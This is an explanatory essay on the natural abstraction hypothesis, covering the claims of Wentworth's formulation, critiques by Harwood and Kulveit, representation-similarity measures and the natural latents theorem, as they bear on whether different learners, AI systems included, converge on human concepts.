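# Limited capacity and partial learning as explanations for divergent representations under the natural abstraction hypothesis

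## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis claim, and which of its words are hedges?

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the physical world lends itself to certain compact summaries, that human concepts such as "tree" or "temperature" are largely among them, and that a wide variety of learners, from brains to artificial neural networks, come to use approximately the same ones. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), gave the hypothesis its usual wording in 2021, but related ideas are older. Philosophers have long argued over "natural kinds", categories that belong to nature rather than to human convention, and machine-learning researchers study a similar question under the names "universality" and "convergent learning".

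The natural abstraction hypothesis does not require every learner to have every concept. A learner with little memory, little data or no vision may learn only some of them. So when two neural networks represent the same images differently, a defender can reply that at least one of them has learned only part of a shared set of concepts. This limited-learner explanation will sometimes be correct, but if used freely it would protect the hypothesis from almost any evidence. How much divergence it can explain depends on what exactly the hypothesis claims.

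### Information that matters far away

An abstraction is a summary that throws information away. Wentworth's test for which information to keep is distance. Take some part of the world, X, and ask what about X would help to predict things far from it in space or time. If a summary f(X) holds everything useful for predicting some distant thing Y, then

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

and anyone who knows f(X) predicts Y as well as someone who knows X in full. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The interesting case is the one where f(X) takes only a few numbers to write down while X would take billions.

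The standard example is a gas, modeled as many balls bouncing around a sealed box without losing energy. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, and the ideal gas law uses only these three numbers. Everything else is chaotic, because each collision magnifies any small error in an observer's knowledge of the positions and velocities, until even a very precise measurement of the starting state is useless for predicting the current one. The observer's interests make little difference. Even someone who cares only about where one particular molecule will be some time later gains almost nothing from knowing more about the starting state than those three numbers.

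A rotating gear is another example, this time a solid object. It consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do requires only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. The gear also illustrates redundancy, which Wentworth later used for a more formal definition. One can calculate the speed of rotation from any small patch of the metal by averaging the velocities of its atoms and dividing by the distance to the axle, but one can't calculate the velocity of a particular atom from a distant patch.

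This is also the main reason to expect different learners to agree. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair moves, because noise swamps the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse. The same is true for nearly any other creature in the room, whatever it wants. Most ways of discarding information lose something crucial and keep a lot of clutter. According to this argument, learners under pressure to predict their surroundings therefore have few good summaries to choose from.

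### The 2021 wording

Wentworth stated the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He wrote that, for most systems, the information relevant far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, and that summaries of that information are "exactly the high-level abstract objects/concepts typically used by humans". By "natural", he meant that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to use approximately the same" summaries. *Natural Abstraction*, the reference entry on the forum where most of the discussion has taken place, repeats this wording.

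Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts and proposed a type of experiment for each:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a low-dimensional summary captures what matters far away. To test it, simulate something realistic in detail and count the dimensions of the information that travels.
- Human-compatibility: those summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The test is the same simulation, with a check on whether a person would recognise what comes out.
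- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Here the experimenter trains a learner in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, then looks for them inside the learner.

He regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. He saw convergence as closer to a mathematical question, to be addressed by theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments, but said he was not yet sure what those theorems should state.

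Disagreement between two models is evidence about convergence but not about abstractability, since the world could have excellent low-dimensional summaries that half of all learners miss. Convergence is also a claim about what goes on inside a learner. A reader suggested testing it by checking whether different systems make the same predictions and recommend the same actions, but Wentworth declined because two systems can behave identically while using very different internal structures.

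Alignment researchers care whether AI systems learn human concepts because people want things like healthy trees and safe cars, not particular arrangements of atoms. An AI system that already had those concepts would be much easier to instruct and inspect. If AI systems form foreign concepts instead, someone must first find a way to translate between those concepts and human ones, and a good translation may not exist.

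### What convergence contains

The phrase "learn approximately the same summaries" combines several claims. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separated them in 2023, after checking their understanding with Wentworth.

They start from the subset claim, which is that most learners take their abstractions from one common, fairly small set. One learner might track a gear's angle and speed, another its mass, and a third its temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom. The claim allows learners to differ a good deal, but it rules out a world where every learner discards a different part of the available information.

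The subset claim alone does not guarantee that learners acquire recognisable concepts. Suppose one learner tracks a gear's rotational speed ω and its temperature T separately, while another tracks only ω^α·T^β, for some numbers α and β. Both draw on the same small pool of information. But because α and β can vary smoothly, there are endlessly many such mixtures, each keeping slightly different information from its neighbours. According to the discreteness claim, learners settle on ω and on T, with no continuum of equally good alternatives between them, rather than spreading out across these mixtures. A variable like ω^α·T^β is a blended feature, and a learner that relies on one has not acquired a subset of the natural abstractions.

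This is the boldest part of the hypothesis, and an early commenter on Wentworth's post disputed it, arguing that concepts should shift continuously with small changes in a learner's values, algorithm, training or senses. Wentworth replied with an example of points in six clumps, arranged in two rows of three. Clustering algorithms will differ slightly on the edges of the clumps. Some will return six clusters, cruder ones will return the two rows or the three columns, and a very poor one will return a single cluster. But he would not expect a continuous range of answers between six clusters and one. He also pointed out that people can learn what a word means from a handful of examples, which would be very hard if the possible meanings formed a continuum.

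The picture helps, but it assumes that the world is clumpy in the relevant way, which is the point in dispute. Chan, Lang and Jenner expected some blur, since slightly different versions of an abstraction will suit learners with different values and environments. They took the claim to be that the blur is small enough that neighbouring abstractions stay distinct.

Even if natural abstractions form a discrete common set, two learners could hold subsets that barely overlap, so an advanced AI system might think in natural abstractions that no person understands. Under the learnability claim, which addresses this possibility, general-purpose learners, including humans, can in principle acquire any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant to them. An important exception is that some abstractions may be too complex for a human brain. Wentworth's example is the typical DNA sequence of a tree,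 which is natural because many trees share it, making it informative about distant things. Nobody can hold the sequence in mind, but people can still refer to it and work out some of its properties without being able to write it down.

The last of the four claims is that humans and machine-learning models are among the learners that use natural abstractions. This does not imply that they use every natural abstraction, and there may be some that no human has ever used.

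### Snow

Wentworth illustrates a missing abstraction with a prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator, whose members never see snow and never form the concept. If they moved somewhere cold, they would quickly recognise snow as a distinct kind of thing. Their earlier ignorance is not evidence against the hypothesis, because nothing they had seen required the concept. Evidence against it would be a group that had seen plenty of snow but settled on a slightly different category, so similar that examples could not show which of the two a speaker meant. Dividing snow into finer categories, such as powder and slush, is consistent with the hypothesis as long as each category is unambiguous.

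A learner can fail to acquire an abstraction through lack of interest as well as lack of data. An alien that observes the Earth but cares about nothing on its surface will probably have no concept of a tree. Partial learning means acquiring some natural abstractions and not others. It can result from too little data or training, missing senses, no incentive, or too little capacity to store and compute.

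The snow story is persuasive because we know the cause beforehand and can test it. The islanders have never seen snow, so we could show them some, and if they still failed to form the concept, the explanation would be wrong. Two neural networks trained on the same images often have no such obvious gap, and saying that one of them "must have lacked something" is a much weaker claim than saying that someone has never seen snow.

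Discussion of a December 2021 summary of the hypothesis distinguished a strong version, in which there is one definitive abstraction for humans and AI systems to converge on, from a weaker one, in which different learners choose differently from a limited stock of useful abstractions. One commenter thought the two were compatible. In the commenter's view, there is one complete summary of all the information that noise doesn't wipe out, unique except for how it is written, and real predictors learn different parts of it depending on what they cannot sense or do not care about.

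The same commenter also suggested that learners approach the natural abstraction gradually, with more knowledge, data and time, and often break their earlier concepts on the way, as physicists did in moving from classical to quantum mechanics. On this view, weaker learners hold rough approximations to the full summary and may rely on concepts that a stronger learner throws out. If they instead hold parts of the summary, a stronger learner could have everything they have. Only this second view fits the subset claim as Chan, Lang and Jenner stated it.

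### The words that leave room

Several words in these formulations decide what would count as a counterexample.

"Approximately" allows two learners' versions of an abstraction to differ, but the 2021 wording doesn't specify how much. A critic and a defender can therefore disagree about whether the same mismatch matters.

"A wide variety" limits the claim to an unspecified class of learners. In 2021 Wentworth said he did not know exactly where the boundary of this class lay, only that it had something to do with limited computation and with evolution, in a sense broad enough to include the gradual training of neural networks. By 2023 his working guess was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that the hypothesis also tacitly assumes learners with roughly similar senses.

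The hedge "most" qualifies different things in different statements of the hypothesis. The 2021 text applies it to physical systems, and Chan, Lang and Jenner apply it to learners. In slides hosted by the Topos Institute, Wentworth applied it to human concepts too, which is a weaker claim than the 2021 definition's "exactly". A single human concept that didn't fit, perhaps "justice", would contradict the definition but not the claim in the slides.

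"Can learn" is another kind of hedge because it concerns ability, so a network that lacks an abstraction does not contradict the claim. A critic would have to show that the network would still lack the abstraction after suitable training, and that the exception for abstractions too big to fit does not apply.

One reader of the 2023 breakdown complained that whenever he found two systems that failed to share an abstraction they ought to share, he could tell himself that "the hypothesis is only most". The complaint is fair. Any sensible claim about minds in general needs some qualification, and each of these words is reasonable by itself, but using them in turn makes it too easy to explain away a mismatch. The mismatch might be small enough to ignore. If it is large, one of the learners may fall outside the class, and if both fall inside it, one may not have finished learning. The discreteness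 claim is the hardest to defend this way, because partial learning explains why a concept is absent but does not obviously explain why capable, well-trained learners would settle on a range of blends.

### Representations and similarity scores

Most of the evidence on convergence comes from comparing representations in neural networks. When a network processes a photograph, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations of its artificial neurons. That list is the layer's representation of the photograph.

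Researchers often compare two networks by showing both the same pictures and measuring, within each network, how similar the representations of every pair of pictures are. If both networks place cats close to dogs and far from trucks, they are organising the pictures in a similar way, even if their individual neurons behave differently. Comparing the networks neuron by neuron rarely works, because they may have different numbers of neurons, and even when they share a design, the seventeenth neuron in one usually has nothing to do with the seventeenth in the other.

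A similarity score turns this into one number. In a common version, linear centred kernel alignment, K_ij is the similarity between the first network's representations of pictures i and j (the dot product of the two lists, after subtracting the average list), and L_ij is the same for the second network. The score is

s = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of pictures. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when the two tables of similarities match up to an overall scale. Divergence, in experiments of this kind, means a score well short of 1.

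The gear example shows that such a score may reveal little about why two learners' representations differ. Suppose the speeds and temperatures of a collection of gears vary independently, and by equal amounts on a logarithmic scale. Learner A has two internal variables, log ω and log T. Learner B has only log ω. Learner C has only the sum log ω + log T, which is the logarithm of the blend ω·T. B is a perfect case of partial learning, while C is the kind of learner that should not occur if the discreteness claim is true. Yet the formula gives the same score, 1/√2 or about 0.71, whether A is compared with B or with C. To tell the harmless case (B) from the damaging one (C), an experimenter has to find out what the learner's single variable tracks.

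## Which differences between learners does the hypothesis excuse?

The phrase "a wide variety" is meaningful only if the learners it covers can differ in ways that might have given them different concepts. In *Abstractions are not Natural* (November 2024), Alfred Harwood asked when a defender of the hypothesis would accept two learners with different abstractions as a refutation. He considered four kinds of difference and thought a defender would excuse each one. He himself thought that learners share abstractions almost entirely because they are alike, and hardly at all because of how the world is.

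### Senses, surroundings, constraints and goals

Suppose two systems explore the same world with the same goals and differ only in that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first forms an abstraction for "blue", the obvious explanation is the difference in cameras. Harwood suspected that, for any abstraction, someone could build a system that fails to form it by changing what the system can sense.

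A learner can lack a concept because its surroundings never exposed it to the thing, as with the islanders who had never seen snow. Harwood gives the example of a Sentinel Islander who has no concept of a laptop computer.

A learner's constraints can matter just as much. A tarantula has no good abstraction for "Bulgaria", and more information about Bulgaria would not give it one, because its brain lacks the capacity.

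Learners can also differ in their goals. Honeybees have an abstraction for the dance that tells them where to find nectar, and humans do not naturally form it. Harwood expected a defender to answer that a person can learn the bees' abstraction from a short description, which seems to support the hypothesis. He replied that people learn it only if they care about understanding bees, and that even those who cared a great deal needed years of study. If two learners converge only when one is trying to understand the other, he wanted people to stop writing that learners "naturally converge".

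### The pixel game

The bee example mixes several differences, since bees also have different senses and much smaller brains. To separate them, Harwood invented a game. The world is a 6 by 6 grid of pixels, each black or white. A player sees all 36 at once, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the square under the cursor. After a million steps, the player gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Then the game starts again with a new random board.

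A player with plenty of memory can win with a list of 72 rules, two for each of the 36 squares. When the cursor is on the first square, for example, one rule has the player flip it and move on if it is white, and the other has the player just move on if it is black. A player whose training heavily penalises long programs will tend to find a shorter program that flips white squares in the top half, flips black squares in the bottom half, and otherwise moves on. That program takes four rules, plus a definition of the two halves.

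Both players score perfectly, but only the second has the abstractions "top half" and "bottom half", which keep what matters about a square and drop its exact coordinates.

A defender of the hypothesis would presumably attribute the difference to training, and expect the two players to converge under similar pressure. Harwood therefore changed the game so that both players must keep their programs short and differ only in how they score. One still scores on the two halves, while the other gets points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner 4-by-4 square. Harwood expected the first player to form the categories "top half" and "bottom half" and the second to form "outer rim" and "middle square", since neither has any use for the other's categories. This is a thought experiment, but the prediction is plausible.

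One commenter objected that the board itself has no halves, since only the scoring rule separates the third row from the fourth. On this view, the halves come from the player's goal and are not natural abstractions of the game. But if both players share one board, each has to predict what the other will do, and the commenter would then expect both to learn all four categories, given enough learning ability.

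This rescues the hypothesis but also weakens it. If other agents' goals are part of the environment, then learners that interact with different agents are in different environments, and almost everyone agrees that a difference in environment excuses a difference in representations.

With all four provisos, the hypothesis becomes the much weaker claim that a wide variety of learners will converge if they have similar senses, similar environments, similar constraints and pressures, and similar goals. Harwood thought learners this similar were hardly "a wide variety", and that the claim was too close to what he called the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, that learners will converge if they are identical.

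Harwood did suggest ways to save the hypothesis. Defenders could name particular abstractions that survive any change of senses, pressures or goals, or they could measure similarity properly. For the first, a commenter offered the counting numbers, "full" and "empty", and "bigger" and "smaller". For the second, Alex Altair, whose conversation with Harwood helped to prompt the essay, suggested that small changes in a learner's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, so that two learners would need exponentially different goals to end up with very different abstractions. Harwood liked the idea but had not seen any work that measured these distances. The idea would also have to fit the claim that natural abstractions are discrete. If they are separate items, a small change in goals should add or remove an item or change nothing, rather than shift every concept slightly.

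A more cautious defender could keep the claim that the world has objectively good summaries and drop, for now, the claim that most learners find them. Restoring the second claim would require a proof that those summaries are also the most useful ones. Harwood sketched a theorem of this kind, under which an agent could beat a random strategy at a goal only if the goal can be stated in terms of the natural abstractions.

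### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth replied in the comments and accepted much less of this than Harwood had expected. He did agree that if learners develop in different environments and end up with different abstractions, the difference is weak evidence about the hypothesis.

He accepted different senses only as a temporary excuse for divergence. The more two learners' senses differ, the more capable both must be before they converge. Humans can't see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, yet all of these became useful abstractions as human capabilities grew. Another commenter pointed out that deaf-blind people can use the abstractions other people use, and that Helen Keller learned to speak without being able to hear.

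According to Wentworth, differences in constraints, selection pressures and goals do not excuse divergent representations. He called a lack of convergence across such differences "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis.

But he made this conditional on the pressures, goals and environment rewarding fairly general-purpose capabilities, and on the learner actually achieving them. A narrower or weaker learner will typically use some subset of the natural abstractions, and weak learners with similar senses or goals will tend to use more similar subsets. His one firm prediction for weak learners, which follows from discreteness, is that nobody should find them using a continuum of abstractions.

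Wentworth has explained elsewhere why generality helps with some goals. In some games, a player does not find out how to win until late in the game. Before then, the player still benefits from gathering resources and information and building tools with many uses, because these will probably help whatever the winning condition turns out to be. A learner in this position needs many abstractions and the ability to pick up new ones quickly.

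Harwood checked his understanding with the extreme case of an agent that wants particular atoms in exact positions, a goal that mentions no abstractions. He took Wentworth to be claiming that the universe would force even this agent to use the natural abstractions or fail. Wentworth agreed with everything except "force". The agent could do without them, perhaps by simulating the world at the quantum level or by training on enormous amounts of data, but it would need exponentially more resources. He wrote that reasoning that is both efficient and correct "routes through natural abstractions", since lower-level reasoning is correct but inefficient, and reasoning with an abstraction that does not match the world produces wrong predictions and poor actions.

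In the pixel game, a learner can easily store the 72 rules for a 6-by-6 board, so it has little reason to look for a shorter program. On a 1,000-by-1,000 board, the list grows to two million rules, while the short program still has four. The real world is far larger than either board, so a learner that tried to do without abstractions would run out of memory almost immediately.

| What differs or is limited | Does the hypothesis excuse divergence? | What it still predicts |
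|---|---|---|
| Environment | Yes | Capable learners that move into the same environment pick up the same abstractions |
| Senses | Only at low capability | Agreement grows as learners become more capable and find indirect ways to detect things |
| Constraints and selection pressures | No, once learners have general-purpose capabilities | Agreement in spite of the difference |
| Goals | No, once learners have general-purpose capabilities | Agreement in spite of the difference, even when the goals are strange |
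| General capability | Yes | A weak learner uses a subset of the natural abstractions, and no continuum appears |
| Almost unlimited computing power or data | Yes, in principle | Nearly all highly capable systems that exist in practice use natural abstractions |

By these standards neither version of the pixel game is a counterexample, because a game with a single fixed scoring rule does not reward general capability. A fairer test would change the rule from game to game and keep a tight limit on program length in every game. One rule could use halves, another the rim and middle, and perhaps a third diagonals. Two players trained on different mixtures of rules should then end up with the same abstractions, though it is not obvious which ones. A player that tracks the cursor's row and column can work out whether the cursor is in the top half, on the rim or on a diagonal, so the players might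 share coordinates and compute everything else when they need it.

Wentworth's reply also allows an excuse that Harwood had not listed, which is error. He wrote that a learner has some freedom over which natural abstractions it uses, but that it can also simply be wrong about some things. *Convergence of abstractions*, an outline of one research group's questions, includes the question of how to tell these cases apart. People disagree about whether a particular colour is blue or green, and about how "freedom" applies to a particular situation, and it is often unclear whether someone has made an error or the two sides want different things. If a difference can always be explained as an error, a critic needs an independent way to show that neither learner has made one.

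### Who counts as capable?

The hypothesis now depends mostly on the meaning of "general-purpose capabilities". Wentworth wrote that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. This is a bold prediction if it means that learners that can do a great many different things will have the same abstractions. It is useless as a definition, because a learner without the expected abstractions would then not count as capable, and Wentworth's canonical falsifier could never happen.

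The hypothesis remains a prediction only if we judge a learner's capability by what it does. *General agents contain world models* (2025) measures capability by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. Its main theorem is that any agent whose regret stays within a bound, across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof includes an algorithm that takes the agent's policy (its choice of action for each situation and goal) and returns an approximation of the environment's transition function (the rule for what follows each action). The approximation improves as the agent performs better or can reach more complex goals. Because regret is defined without reference to abstractions, using it to decide which learners are capable doesn't make the hypothesis circular.

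However, the theorem does not prove that representations converge, because two agents with equally accurate models could in principle store their knowledge differently, one as a handful of concepts and the other as an enormous list.

According to *Representing Beauty* (2025), Vafidis and colleagues proved that agents which optimally solve several evidence-accumulation tasks at once must form "disentangled" representations, in which separate variables represent separate aspects of the world. In these tasks, an agent builds up a judgement from a stream of noisy observations. Because disentangled representations don't blend several aspects into one feature, the theorem supports discreteness as well as convergence, at least for this family of tasks. Real learners are rarely optimal, though, so the hypothesis still needs a similar result for learners that are merely good.

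There is also some reason to doubt that pressure to predict well always leads a learner to the right abstraction. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers agents that choose among abstractions by how well each predicts a target. For some targets, a coarse abstraction that merges two states requiring different actions can outscore the true one however the agent behaves, and the agent cannot discover the mistake from any amount of data it generates by acting through the coarse abstraction. The paper proposes scoring abstractions by how well they predict the value of the agent's actions. But then the agent's goal helps to select its abstractions, which is roughly what Harwood was worried about.

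Wentworth could answer that an agent stuck with the coarse abstraction performs badly and is therefore not very capable. That would be fair as long as the poor performance shows up in a test of behaviour and isn't just inferred from the missing abstraction.

Even with a good test, suitable learners are hard to find. The falsifier is a pair of generally capable learners with really different constraints or goals that fail to converge in the same environment. One obvious comparison is between people and large language models (AI systems trained to predict text). The models learn from text that people wrote, so any concepts they share with people may come from that text.

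Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system, but he expects much larger differences in concepts that involve the system's own workings. For example, the system may have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness is not in the environment and the system has nothing like effort. This difference would be hard to excuse under the hypothesis if the system were highly capable, since different constraints are not supposed to matter. But a system that has to predict what people will do would presumably need some idea of what they find easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) put the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right in their disagreement over natural abstraction at maybe 10 to 20%.

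### Which learners belong to the class?

Another way to allow fewer excuses is to list the learners that the hypothesis covers. The reader who complained that "most" could accommodate any counterexample wanted something like this, and asked why the claim doesn't name animal brains and artificial neural networks if it is about those. Harwood ran into the same problem in conversation. When he pointed out that lots of systems do not share abstractions, people would agree that this was obvious and move on to some other feature of the hypothesis, without treating it as evidence against anything. He suggested dropping the name "natural abstraction hypothesis" for a while and just discussing what people think is true about the world.

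Wentworth tries to answer this question by proposing the class of "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". A distributed system spreads its work over many parts, as brains and neural networks do. Local selection improves a system in small steps from its current state, as evolution and neural network training do. Wentworth chose this standard as a compromise between two others. Defining "natural" as merely useful to a wide variety of agents would include structures that step-by-step improvement never reaches, while defining it as necessary for some tasks would leave out too much.

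The proposal has the advantage that one can check whether a system belongs to the class without looking at its abstractions. But the class is very broad. It includes a tarantula's brain, which is a distributed system that evolution produced by local selection. If training counts as selection, it also includes a neural network that has learned to play the pixel game square by square because nothing in its training penalised length. So the class still needs the capability condition.

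Another commenter on Harwood's essay proposed limiting the claim to optimisation systems, roughly meaning systems that steer towards some outcome. This commenter would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if different AI systems represented reality in different ways. The commenter thought the hypothesis was true under restricted assumptions, and that the main question was how restricted they were.

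Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a group working on learning theory for AI alignment, thinks the answer has to come from the study of learning. If the claim is that all minds learn the same abstractions, someone should work out which abstractions a learner can acquire, and how many examples and how much computation it needs. A critic could then calculate in advance whether a given learner had enough data and computing power to learn a given abstraction. Limited capacity would excuse a failure to learn it only if the learner had too little data or computing power.

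Kosoy has also sketched a possible theorem about convergence. Each agent passes through a series of beliefs as it gains time or computing resources. For every stage that one agent reaches, the other should eventually reach a stage whose beliefs are compatible in a precise sense, perhaps up to an error that shrinks at later stages. She conjectured this for agents that treat themselves as part of the physical universe and have access to similar information. The conjecture fails for agents that reason as if they stood outside the universe, because each is biased by its own point of view. Even if the theorem is true, the agents would agree only about which world they are in. Kosoy noted that this agreement need not extend to how their beliefs are structured, so it seems insufficient for natural abstractions, and she suggested looking for a version that also covers structure.

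Learning theory may not be enough by itself. In an earlier discussion of Wentworth's work, one participant answered a similar request by arguing that showing learners *can* acquire an abstraction efficiently does not show that a wide variety of them *will*. Two quite different abstractions might both be easy to learn. Results about learnability could rule out bad excuses for a missing abstraction, but they would not show which of several easily learned abstractions a learner acquires.

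### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

In May 2026, Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, published the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which includes the provisos in the claim itself. It is named after convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but look alike because they all needed to move through water quickly and efficiently. Kulveit argued that learners likewise arrive at the same abstraction when they face similar pressures in similar environments. He presented this claim as less ambitious than the natural abstraction hypothesis and more likely to be true.

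Convergent features in biology often depend on something that could have been different. The shark's shape requires a backbone, which evolved only once, and squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same sea with completely different bodies. Kulveit expects the same of abstractions, so learners may agree reliably under one design and training method but not under another. His main example is image classifiers, which seem to share human concepts such as "apple" until someone slightly alters a picture to fool them. Classifiers that have to give the same answer at several resolutions share those concepts much more robustly.

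Kulveit still expects learners to agree on many concepts. Computation uses energy everywhere, so every learner has a reason to compress. He would expect aliens to have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of objects just because they live under the same physics. If they also lived at a similar scale and acted in similar surroundings, he would expect them to have containers, paths and tools. He would expect them to have concepts of apples, money and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data. The more two learners have in common, the more of these concepts they should share.

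The two hypotheses disagree about whether learners with different goals and pressures should converge. If two highly capable learners in the same environment have different goals and fail to converge, that would be evidence against Wentworth's version, but it is roughly what Kulveit's predicts. Convergence between similar learners is much less informative, because both hypotheses predict it. Most of the available evidence is of this kind. According to *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), most results suggest that different models trained for a similar task can sometimes show some kind of convergence.

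Brains provide a better comparison. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that brains and artificial networks have about as little in common as two learners could. Evolution and development shaped the brain under a strict energy budget, while engineers train networks towards an explicit objective with abundant computing power. Yet their representations measurably align, which suggests that the result is not an accident of one training procedure. The paper answers the objection that both see similar images and solve similar recognition tasks by saying that their constraints still differ profoundly. The constraints do differ, which counts against Harwood's claim that learners need similar constraints. But if the images and tasks are similar, the comparison cannot show that different goals lead to the same abstractions.

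Several readers of Kulveit's post doubted that he had described a separate hypothesis. One argued that the pressures that matter are close to universal, since every learner needs to predict well and use time and memory efficiently. If convergence requires only these pressures, convergent abstractions are hard to tell from natural ones, though the reader admitted that the hypothesis would be weaker and less interesting if convergence required more. The same reader thought that learners with different senses should still share many abstractions, perhaps alongside some peculiar ones. Another reader pointed out that biologists can explain wings by convergent evolution or by the physical laws of flight, and that both explanations describe the same phenomenon.

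They have a point, but the two explanations can still lead to different expectations about particular concepts. Kulveit's example is "good". Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, has learned a fairly general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural, more capable systems should keep it. If systems converge on it only under a narrow range of training methods, it may match the human concept in most situations but differ from it under strong optimisation. Kulveit did not claim to know which is true. The reader who defended universal pressures guessed that "good" as humans know it is not a natural abstraction, but allowed that it might be. Another suggested that human cultures share the concept because humans are social primates, and that intelligent creatures descended from something like ants might not share it.

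The last dispute was about what makes a grouping natural. One reader argued that things are close together only relative to some way of describing them. Colours that cluster tightly when described by their red, green and blue components may scatter when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Natural abstractions would therefore require a natural way of describing things, whereas Kulveit's hypothesis requires only that learners happen to describe things in similar ways.

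A defender of natural abstractions replied that information theory avoids the problem. In the defender's example, dots are drawn at random from two overlapping sources, and the whole picture is then distorted smoothly and reversibly until no clusters are visible. The shortest description of the picture still includes two sources, and one can still guess fairly well which source each dot came from. The example shows that a concept can survive a change of description, but a single example does not establish that information theory picks out one privileged set of concepts. The critic's broader point was that nobody has established this.

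## How different may two abstractions be and still count as approximately the same?

No single number could define "approximately" for every concept, but for a simple enough concept we can work out how far apart two learners' abstractions should be.

### Two estimates of one coin

Suppose two learners each estimate how often a fair coin lands heads, using separate batches of flips. The standard error of an estimate, roughly its typical distance from the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true frequency of heads and n is the number of flips. With 100 flips each, the standard error is 0.05. The two learners' errors are independent, so the typical gap between their estimates is √2 times as large, or about 0.07. With 10,000 flips each, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the typical gap to about 0.007.

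Now suppose their estimates differ by 0.2. After 100 flips each, fewer than one pair of learners in a hundred would be this far apart, but a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could still attribute the gap to chance. After 10,000 flips each, the gap is 28 times the typical one, and chance can't explain it. Perhaps one learner saw a different coin or miscounted, or is estimating something other than the frequency of heads.

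Limited capacity also allows for some difference between estimates. If a learner has room for only one decimal place, rounding moves its estimate by up to 0.05. After 10,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, two such learners might store 0.5 and 0.6, and more flips might not bring them together. But rounding can't explain a gap much larger than 0.1. Critics and defenders of the hypothesis could agree on the tolerance before seeing the estimates, since it follows from how much evidence and memory the learners had.

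### Natural latents

Few concepts can be compared as single numbers in a shared format. Comparing the rest requires measuring how much of one learner's concept could be worked out from the other's. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) does this for a particular class of latent variables. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the bias of a coin.

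Take two pieces of the world, X₁ and X₂, which might be two batches of flips or two separate chunks of a gas. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. One is mediation, which means that once you know Λ, neither piece tells you anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The bias of a coin is a mediator between two batches of flips. If you know the bias, seeing the first batch doesn't help you predict the second.

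The other condition is redundancy, which means you can work out Λ from either piece alone, as with the gear's speed of rotation. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. You can estimate nearly the same temperature from any chunk of the gas, and chunks that are far enough apart share no other information.

Both conditions hold exactly only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know that shared value. Since this is rare, Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors and measure them in bits. The entropy H(A | B) is the average number of bits about A that you still lack once you know B. The redundancy error ε_red is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂). The mediation error ε_med is the amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still share once you know Λ.

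Their main theorem compares any latent Λ that mediates with any latent Λ′ that is redundant:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell proved this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an algebraic proof. Suppose someone knows Λ and wants to know Λ′. If they look at X₁, they will then lack at most ε_red bits of Λ′. What they learn about Λ′ from X₁ is at most what they learn from it about X₂ and Λ′ together. Because Λ mediates, they learn at most ε_med bits about X₂. Anyone who knows X₂ lacks at most ε_red bits of Λ′, so X₁ can add at most ε_red bits about Λ′ once X₂ is known. The three amounts sum to the bound, ε_med + 2ε_red.

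If two learners each have a natural latent for the same two pieces, the theorem applies in both directions, so each latent nearly determines the other. The difference allowed by "approximately the same" is then a definite number of bits.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved a converse, that a learner can be guaranteed that anyone else's mediating latent will determine its own only if its own latent is natural. The other learner could use X₁ or X₂ itself as a latent, since each mediates trivially, so the first learner's latent has to be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

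### When the bound excludes nothing

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias. Carol, who considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is almost redundant, with an error of 0.058 bits, because the second batch nearly always gives the same median as the first. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias lacks at most about 0.12 bits of the one bit in Carol's first median, which is a strong result.

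With smaller batches, the bound would be useless. If each batch were a single flip, the redundancy error would be 0.92 bits and the bound 1.84 bits, but uncertainty about a choice between heads and tails can't exceed one bit. In general, the bound excludes nothing unless ε_med + 2ε_red is smaller than H(Λ′), the total information in the latent. A defender who appeals to the theorem therefore has to measure the errors and show that they are small by this standard.

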